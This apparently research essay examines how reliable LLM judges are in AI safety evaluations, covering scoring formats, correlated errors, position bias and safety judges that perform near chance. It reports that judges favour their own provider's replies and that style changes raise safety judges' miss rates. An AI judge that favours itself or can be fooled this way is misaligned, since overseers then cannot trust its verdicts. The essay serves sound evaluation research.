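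These figures give a rough estimate of the reliability of the judge's score. If alpha is the reliability of one person's scores, the average of five people's scores has a reliability of 0.93. The judge's correlation with a noise-free human average would then be 0.84 / √0.93, or about 0.87. If that average is the standard, the judge's score is as accurate as an unbiased score with a reliability of about 0.76. The sample deliberately included clear failures and clear passes, so this reliability could be lower for a model that nearly always behaves well.

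LLM judges match human ratings more closely on simpler properties. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges' scores agreed with average human ratings at an alpha of 0.91 to 0.94 for toxicity, depending on how detailed the prompt was, and 0.96 for sentiment. The rated texts were single sentences written to cover the whole range, which are easier to rate than long transcripts.

More open-ended judgments are much noisier. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, the average of six models' scores had a reliability of 0.96 for toxicity, but 0.63 for open-ended questions and 0.57 for summaries. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of one model is about 0.81 for toxicity, 0.22 for the open-ended questions and 0.18 for the summaries. The last two figures overstate the noise for an evaluator who uses one good judge, because they count constant offsets between models as error and include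 a small model, Mistral-7B. The same calculation gives a single human rater a reliability of 0.43 for the questions and 0.53 for the summaries.

Noise in individual scores may matter little when an evaluator compares models. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three judges score writing by 32 models on 100 tasks. The judges' rankings of the models by average score correlated at 0.99. Their scores for individual responses agreed less, with a correlation of 0.72 and an intraclass correlation of 0.67.

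Averaging explains much of this gap, because it cuts the standard deviation of independent errors to a tenth over 100 tasks. The models were also easy to rank because their average scores ranged from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. Agreement was weaker on the best models' responses, with intraclass correlations of 0.38 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.52 for the largest Qwen3 reasoning model, perhaps because good responses differ less from one another. Song and colleagues had no human scores, so we can't tell from these figures whether the judges were right.

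### The break-even point

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models a judge in a way that helps determine how reliable a yes/no answer must be to measure a behavior better than a noisy graded score. In this model, the judge forms a noisy impression of the transcript and reports the band that impression falls in. A five-point scale has four thresholds between bands, and a yes/no question has one.

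Let R_g be the reliability of the graded scores, and R_b the reliability of the impression behind a direct yes/no answer. If severity is normally distributed and the errors are random, the graded score correlates with severity at √R_g. The impression behind the yes/no answer correlates with it at √R_b, and reducing that impression to yes or no multiplies the correlation by d, which is 0.80 when the judge flags half the transcripts and 0.47 when it flags 5%. The yes/no answer is therefore the better measure only if d × √R_b is greater than √R_g, which means

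R_b > R_g / d²

| Share flagged | R_b needed if R_g is 0.2 | R_b needed if R_g is 0.35 | R_b needed if R_g is 0.5 | Yes/no can't win if R_g is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.71 | impossible | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.89 | impossible | impossible | 0.22 |
| 1% | impossible | impossible | impossible | 0.07 |

When a judge flags half the transcripts, a yes/no answer can beat a graded score with a reliability of 0.5, but only if the judge's underlying impression has a reliability above 0.79. When the judge flags 5% of transcripts, a graded score with a reliability above about 0.22 beats even a yes/no answer based on a perfectly reliable impression. Averaging two graded scores raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.67, which a single yes/no answer can't beat even when the judge flags half the transcripts. Yes/no answers can also be averaged, but the result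 is a graded score.

The formula also shows why equal agreement doesn't mean equal validity. Suppose two raters' impressions correlate at 0.8, which gives their five-point scores a weighted kappa of 0.75. Two other raters have clearer impressions, which correlate at 0.92, but they answer yes half the time and no half the time, so their kappa is also 0.75. The five-point scores correlate with severity at 0.84 and the yes/no answers at 0.77, a difference that an evaluator choosing by agreement would miss.

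Several assumptions favor the graded score:

- The scale has many levels in use. If a reliability of 0.5 describes the impression behind five equally used levels, the yes/no question needs only 0.70 instead of 0.79. If the judge uses only two values, the graded score loses its advantage.
- Severity is normally distributed. With the exponential distribution, where a few transcripts are much worse than the rest, the limit at 5% flagged rises from 0.22 to about 0.47.
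- Neither format is biased. If a graded question leads the judge to reward politeness and a specific yes/no question doesn't, reliability alone can't settle the comparison.
- The behavior is a matter of degree. For a true category, differences within each group are only error.

A judge's reliability also falls when the transcripts are alike, for example from 0.67 on a varied sample to 0.18 on transcripts whose true severity varied a third as much. That is below the limit of 0.22, so yes/no scoring could in principle be better, but only if R_b exceeded 0.82 on the same transcripts, and their similarity lowers R_b too.

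For capable judges, premise 4 holds in most cases that matter to safety evaluators. The reliability estimates for single scores, 0.58 to 0.81, are all far above the limit for rare failures. With an even split, a yes/no impression would need a reliability of 0.90 to beat GPT-4o-mini's graded score, which has a reliability of 0.58. The premise is weakest for vague properties with an even split, such as the quality of summaries, where a yes/no impression with a reliability of only 0.29 would beat a single graded score.

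### A test with direct yes/no answers

The calculation does not show how much clearer a judge's impression becomes when the judge has only two possible answers. Gondara and colleagues collected binary scores directly instead of deriving them from graded ones. Their judges scored the same responses for quality as accept or reject, from 1 to 5, and from 0 to 100. The table shows the rank correlations between these scores and reference scores from GPT-4.

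| | DeepSeek | Qwen | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

The 0-to-100 scale did best for every judge, although for Nemotron the yes/no question nearly matched it and clearly beat the 1-to-5 scale. If the judges had answered yes or no simply by splitting the impressions behind their 0-to-100 scores in the middle, the yes/no correlations would have been about 0.61, 0.59 and 0.44, assuming normal distributions. The actual correlations were higher, which fits the idea that a yes/no question is easier to answer well. This benefit was largest for the judge with the noisiest scores, but for every judge it was too small to make up for the lost detail.

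The reference scores came from another language model, so they may share the judges' errors. The practical effect was also small. When Gondara and colleagues trained models on the responses DeepSeek rated highest in each format, no format was reliably better than another. Models trained on the yes/no selections scored lower than those trained on the 1-to-5 selections in all 12 comparisons, but by margins too small for the experiment to confirm.

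### When only one threshold matters

The break-even point applies when the goal is to measure how severe a behavior is. The better format can change if the evaluator only has to decide whether each transcript crosses one line, such as whether to send it to a human reviewer. The graded score then has to be converted to a yes or no, so both formats lose the detail on either side of the line. If both put the line in the right place, the yes/no question gives more correct decisions whenever R_b is greater than R_g, however few transcripts it flags. If half the transcripts fall on each side of the line, raising the reliability from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the share of correct decisions from 75% to 78%.

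A yes/no question makes it harder to put the cutoff in the right place, because the judge decides where it goes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had their ten models mark answers to difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average. With a minimal prompt, 81% of their errors were wrong answers marked correct, compared with 52% with a long, detailed prompt. In a safety evaluation, a similar shift in errors could alter the failure rate even if accuracy stayed the same.

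*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) compares two ways to get yes/no relevance labels for search results from LLM judges, which are asking for a yes or no directly and collecting graded labels, then cutting them at the standard threshold. Judges agreed with people more on yes/no relevance than on graded relevance by Cohen's kappa, partly because having fewer options usually raises agreement. But they also tended to call too many results relevant, and did so more when asked for a yes or no than when their graded labels were converted. Repeating the yes/no question probably wouldn't have corrected the errors, because every model was more than 95% confident in both its wrong and right answers.

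## Raters who agree and are wrong, and raters who disagree for good reason

Repeating a question doesn't correct a mistake that a judge makes every time, and adding judges doesn't correct one they all make. Changing the answer format may not help either, since judges can share an error on a ten-point scale as easily as on a yes/no question. Raters can also disagree without any of them being wrong when a question has more than one defensible answer. An evaluator who relies on agreement alone will trust judges who share an error and distrust raters who reasonably disagree.

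### Two judges with the same blind spot

The reply about the restaurant praises a ruinous plan and then mentions that rents are rising. Suppose two judges treat any reply that mentions a risk as honest. Of 100 replies, 50 are sycophantic, and 20 of those mention a risk, so both judges miss the same 20. Each judge also reverses its usual answer on a random 2% of replies. Two other judges make only random mistakes, each on 10% of replies.

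| | Same blind spot | Independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 79% | 90% |
| Agreement between the two judges | 96% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of nine such judges | 80% | over 99% |

An evaluator without gold labels would choose the judges with the blind spot. Adding more of these judges would barely improve accuracy, while a larger panel of the other kind would be almost perfectly accurate.

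Real judges fall between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten LLM judges correlated with each other at 0.21 on average. If k judges have equally large errors that correlate at r, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, the formula gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the figure Hossain and colleagues give. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

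Choosing more accurate judges doesn't remove the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate frontier models, including models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern, and also finds that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture. For multiple-choice questions, it measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, so models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. Part of the pattern may come from the questions, since accurate models will tend to pick the same wrong answer if it is nearly right.

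Judges of different kinds can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared LLM judges with two products called decision models and found that the two kinds agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The maker of one decision model warns that it may read negation and the scope of a requirement too literally. LLM judges told to watch for both problems still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. The researchers couldn't determine the cause. Similar training is one possibility, but the human raters may also have followed conventions that weren't in the rubric. If the rubric did omit such conventions, it needs correcting more than the judges do.

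Different models' mistakes on the toxicity and sentiment ratings were mostly unrelated, so shared error isn't inevitable. An evaluator has to measure how much the errors overlap on each task, which requires gold labels.

### Consistent and biased

A fixed bias can also make a judge almost perfectly consistent with itself. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers on tasks where the judge picks the better of two answers. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge that ignored the order would pick the first answer half the time. Position bias is how far a judge's rate of picking the first answer is from one half.

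They tested 16 of the judges for position bias and consistency on repeated runs. Two had a position bias above 0.10 but a retest reliability above 0.95, so rerunning them would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 but favored one position about 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 but favored one position about 62% of the time.

Norman and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the most reproducible judges as among the least valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very consistent (0.977), had little position bias (0.038) and matched human preferences better than any other judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched those preferences about as well as Claude Haiku 4.5, despite three times as much position bias. Good and bad judges can both be highly consistent, so researchers can't use consistency to identify which judges to trust.

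How well a judge scores also depends on the choice of gold label. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges at matching people's preferences but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels mark the objectively correct answer. An evaluator who validated it only against preferences would not have found out that it often failed to recognize the correct answer.

Position bias is easy to find because the order of the answers obviously shouldn't matter. It can't occur when a judge scores one transcript at a time, but an evaluator can test for other biases by changing something else that shouldn't affect the score. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of a model's output could increase safety judges' miss rate on harmful outputs by up to 24 percentage points. If a change in style misled every judge in the same way, their agreement would remain high.

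### Four judges and two clinicians

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested whether judges who agreed about medical safety were also right. He took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe reply would ask for the missing information or qualify its advice to account for the gap. Four models replied to each conversation, and the same four then judged all 200 replies as appropriate or not. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician, judged 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them.

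| Rater | Replies judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The judges also tended to be lenient about the same replies. The stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 replies, and each judge approved between 9 and 17 of those. If the judges had made these errors independently, about two of the 24 would have been approved by all four, but eight were.

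Adding judges didn't reliably improve validity. Grok alone agreed with the stricter clinician at a kappa of 0.55. Kappa was 0.30 for a four-judge panel that needed two votes to approve a reply, and 0.56 when all four had to approve. The unanimous rule helped because it counteracts leniency, but an evaluator would need human labels to know that the judges were too lenient. With only 50 replies, the confidence intervals overlap heavily, and Afrasyab calls the comparison exploratory.

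The judges also agreed most on the kinds of prompts where they differed most from the human raters:

| Type of prompt after the deletion | Replies on which all four judges agreed | Judges' approval rate minus the human majority's |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information to answer safely | 88% | 27 points |
| Still answerable | 65% | 14 points |
| Administrative or rewriting task | 56% | 3 points |

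The last two categories overlap, the final figure in the bottom row comes from only eight replies, and the human majority includes Afrasyab's own ratings. Still, an evaluator who kept only the prompts on which the judges agreed would mostly keep prompts where the judges were too lenient by the human standard.

A judge may also share the biases of the model it is judging. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it found inappropriate confidence in 14% of its own replies and ranked second best of the four models. The other three judges found inappropriate confidence in 30%, which moved GPT-5.5 to third, close to last. Across all four models, judges favored replies from their own provider even after Afrasyab adjusted for each judge's overall leniency, although the effect for GPT-5.5 alone wasn't statistically significant.

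### Safety judges under changed conditions

A safety judge that often agrees with people on one set of outputs may agree with them less on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels of whether an output was harmful. The outputs differed from those in the judges' original validation tests. On a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time, while guessing would have scored 50%.

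These figures are low partly because people labeled only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which nearly any judge would get right. The result still matters because published failure rates are based on flagged outputs.

The judges also made many of the same errors. At least three of the four judges were each right no more than 30% of the time when all the other judges were wrong about an output. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have been 51% to 59%. For some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently differed from the human labels. Different definitions of harm may explain part of this gap, since the labelers counted an output as harmful if the model was willing to comply, even if the content was useless.

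The researchers also propose a smaller benchmark with the 41 types of request that judges handled best, on which average accuracy rises to 70%. Its results would be more trustworthy, but it would leave out the requests that judges find hardest. Evaluators face the same tradeoff when they drop rubric items on which judges disagree.

Judges can also disagree about what "safe" means. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges answer yes/no questions about replies to requests for advice or decisions in fields such as finance, and to requests concerning violence and other overt harms. Asked whether the replies were safe, the judges agreed 92% of the time on the overt harms, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. They agreed 74% of the time on the advice, but alpha was −0.04, which is no better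 than chance.

Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. GPT-4o-mini, which had written the replies, gave every reply the same verdict in all six languages tested, so its verdicts were perfectly consistent but couldn't be used to tell one reply from another.

The study had no gold labels, so it can't show which judge was right, and there may be no single right answer. A sensible estimate of someone's credit score is safe if "safe" means only that the content is unlikely to hurt anyone, but unsafe if it also means that a language model should leave such estimates to professionals. The yes/no format doesn't resolve this, because the judges are answering different questions.

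### When a question has several right answers

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one answer. The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* names two causes. An instruction can be ambiguous because the rater lacks context, such as what a speaker intended, or vague because a concept such as "stereotype" is poorly defined.

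Most evaluations use forced choice, where the rater must pick one answer. The alternative is a response set, where the rater marks every answer they consider reasonable. For a yes/no question, the possible response sets are "yes", "no" and "both". The two raters who gave the restaurant reply a 3 and a 4 might each have accepted the other's score, but forced choice recorded a disagreement.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, models how response sets turn into forced choices. Without rater error, its model for a yes/no question is:

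share answering yes = share who accept only yes + share who accept both × chance of picking yes when both are acceptable

Panels with different views can produce the same result. If 60% of raters accept only "yes" and 40% accept only "no", then 60% will answer "yes". If 20% accept only "yes" and 80% accept both answers and choose at random, 60% will also answer "yes". But 40% of the raters in the first panel think "yes" is wrong, and nobody in the second does.

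Evaluators usually combine the raters' forced choices into one gold label per transcript and choose the judge that matches those labels best. Suppose 80 of 100 transcripts have a clear answer and the other 20 are borderline, meaning either answer is reasonable. The human raters happen to answer yes on the borderline transcripts, so the gold label for all 20 is yes. Judge A makes eight mistakes on the clear transcripts and answers yes on every borderline one. Judge B makes no mistakes on the clear transcripts but answers no on every borderline one.

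| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 clear replies | 72 | 80 |
| Matches the gold label on the 20 borderline replies | 20 | 0 |
| Agreement with gold labels | 92% | 80% |
| Answers that the raters consider reasonable | 92% | 100% |

An evaluator using gold labels would choose Judge A, although it made all the real mistakes. Judge B scored lower only because it labeled borderline cases differently from the human raters.

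Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 real rating tasks with nine LLMs. Standard validation, which relies on gold labels, selected a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. That was the largest gap they found, so the usual loss in performance is smaller. The comparison assumes that response sets are the right standard. If raters mark "both" whenever a case would take effort to decide, real errors will be counted as correct.

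The evaluator still has to decide how to count borderline replies. In the example, Judge A would report more sycophancy than Judge B largely because of those 20 replies. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cutoff as a policy decision, such as counting a reply as toxic if at least half the raters would. They also suggest collecting the missing information more simply, by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

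### Differences between groups of raters

People with different backgrounds may consider different answers reasonable. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected safety ratings of AI-generated images from people of different genders, ages and ethnicities, then simulated evaluations in which all the raters came from one group. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged 24 to 28 cases of bias that other groups had marked safe. White raters missed 17 cases of bias that non-white raters flagged.

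The disagreement depended on the kind of harm as well as on the group. South Asian raters also flagged several violent and explicit images that others missed, and Black raters flagged a larger number of violent images. Generation Z raters caught more bias than Millennial and Generation X raters. South Asian raters may have applied a stricter standard overall, since they flagged more in all three categories, but the reported difference for Latinx raters was only in bias. When researchers compare this many groups and types of harm, some differences will arise by chance.

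*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) examines how groups can also differ in how much their scores rise as the harm becomes more severe. In one of its examples, women gave higher harm scores than men to an image made for the request "stubbed toe nothing gory". In another, South Asian Generation Z men gave an image of a person with schizophrenia a 1 (mostly not harmful), while Black Generation Z men gave it a 4 (completely harmful).

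These examples are weak evidence about the groups. The first image had 25 raters. Splitting them by gender, five ethnicities and three generations leaves less than one person per subgroup on average, and one man's score can't show what Black men of his generation think.

If the broader differences are real, an evaluator who raises agreement by recruiting similar raters may miss harms that other people would notice. Dropping raters who often disagree with the majority has the same risk. Both studies concern images, so they don't show how large such differences would be for sycophancy or deception in text.

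### Moss's question

In 1994 the education researcher Pamela Moss argued that there can be validity without reliability. She worried that requiring independent scorers to agree favored standardized tests over richer evidence, such as portfolios of students' work. She proposed an alternative based on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Readers who know the context study all the evidence, debate what it means and revise their views, much as a university department does when it hires a new colleague. If they disagree at first, that gives them a reason to look more closely.

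Schutz and Moss (2004), in *Reasonable decisions in portfolio assessment*, explained why scorers of teaching portfolios find it hard to agree. A scorer has to turn a lot of varied evidence into a coherent story to evaluate it, and different scorers may produce different stories. Raters of long agent transcripts probably face the same difficulty. If an agent never mentions a failed test, one rater may conclude that the agent hid the failure and another that the agent lost track of it.

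Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, replied that there can be validity without reliability if reliability means only KR-20 or a correlation between raters, but not if it means that the evidence is credible enough for the intended conclusion. Someone who uncritically accepts doubtful evidence may reach the right conclusion, but only by coincidence.

Mislevy's second answer puts the burden of proof on anyone who defends a disagreement. If two raters give different verdicts and nobody can explain why, an evaluator can't tell a difference of opinion from a careless mistake. Moss's method partly meets this objection by making readers justify their interpretations with evidence. But in discussion, a reader can give in to someone more senior or more stubborn, so the evaluator should record each rater's verdict beforehand.

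### How to tell disagreement from error

The simplest way to check whether raters disagree because of random mistakes or different standards is to have them score some transcripts again after they've had time to forget their first answers. If two raters had the same standard and made random mistakes equally often, they would agree with each other about as often as each agreed with their own earlier ratings. If each rater repeats 95% of their own answers but the two agree on only 70% of transcripts, random mistakes can't explain most of the disagreement, so the raters must be applying different standards. If each repeats only 70% of their own answers, random mistakes could explain all of it.

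The direction of the disagreements also helps distinguish random mistakes from different standards. In the medical study, the two independent clinicians disagreed on 13 of 50 replies. Their approval rates imply that the more lenient clinician approved 11 of the 13 and the stricter one approved the other two. Random mistakes in applying a shared standard would tend to split more evenly, so the clinicians probably had different thresholds for what counts as appropriate.

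Neither check can show that a rater's standard is good. Qwen 3 8B repeated its answers almost perfectly while favoring one position. Raters therefore also need to give reasons, which the evaluator can check against the transcript and the rubric. Claude Haiku 4.5's objection to financial advice from a language model is defensible, although the model didn't apply it with complete consistency. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, its safety verdicts matched 85% of the time, with an alpha of 0.65.

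Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found a disagreement that no reasonable standard would support. Gemini 2.5 Flash called the Hindi translation of a reply unsafe because it lacked warnings, but called the English original safe although it lacked them too. The evaluator should treat this inconsistency as an error. To address Haiku's objection, the evaluator should ask separately whether the model should give the advice at all and whether the advice is sound. An LLM judge's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, so the evaluator should also check whether the verdict changes when the reason no longer applies.

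An evaluator can compare how much raters agree within groups with how much they agree between groups. Suppose scores from two raters in the same group correlate at 0.8, and scores from raters in different groups correlate at 0.3. In a large panel drawn equally from two such groups, the average correlation would be about 0.55, which could look like noise. But if the disagreement were only noise, pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups would both correlate at about 0.55. A single comparison can show a difference by chance, so the evaluator should check that it recurs with new raters from the same groups and with new transcripts.

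If a disagreement passes these checks, the evaluator should report the results under both standards. In the medical study, the stricter clinician judged 48% of the models' replies inappropriate, while the more lenient one judged 30% inappropriate. Training the two clinicians until they agreed would have produced a single failure rate, and readers wouldn't have known how much it depended on the standard the clinicians were trained to use.
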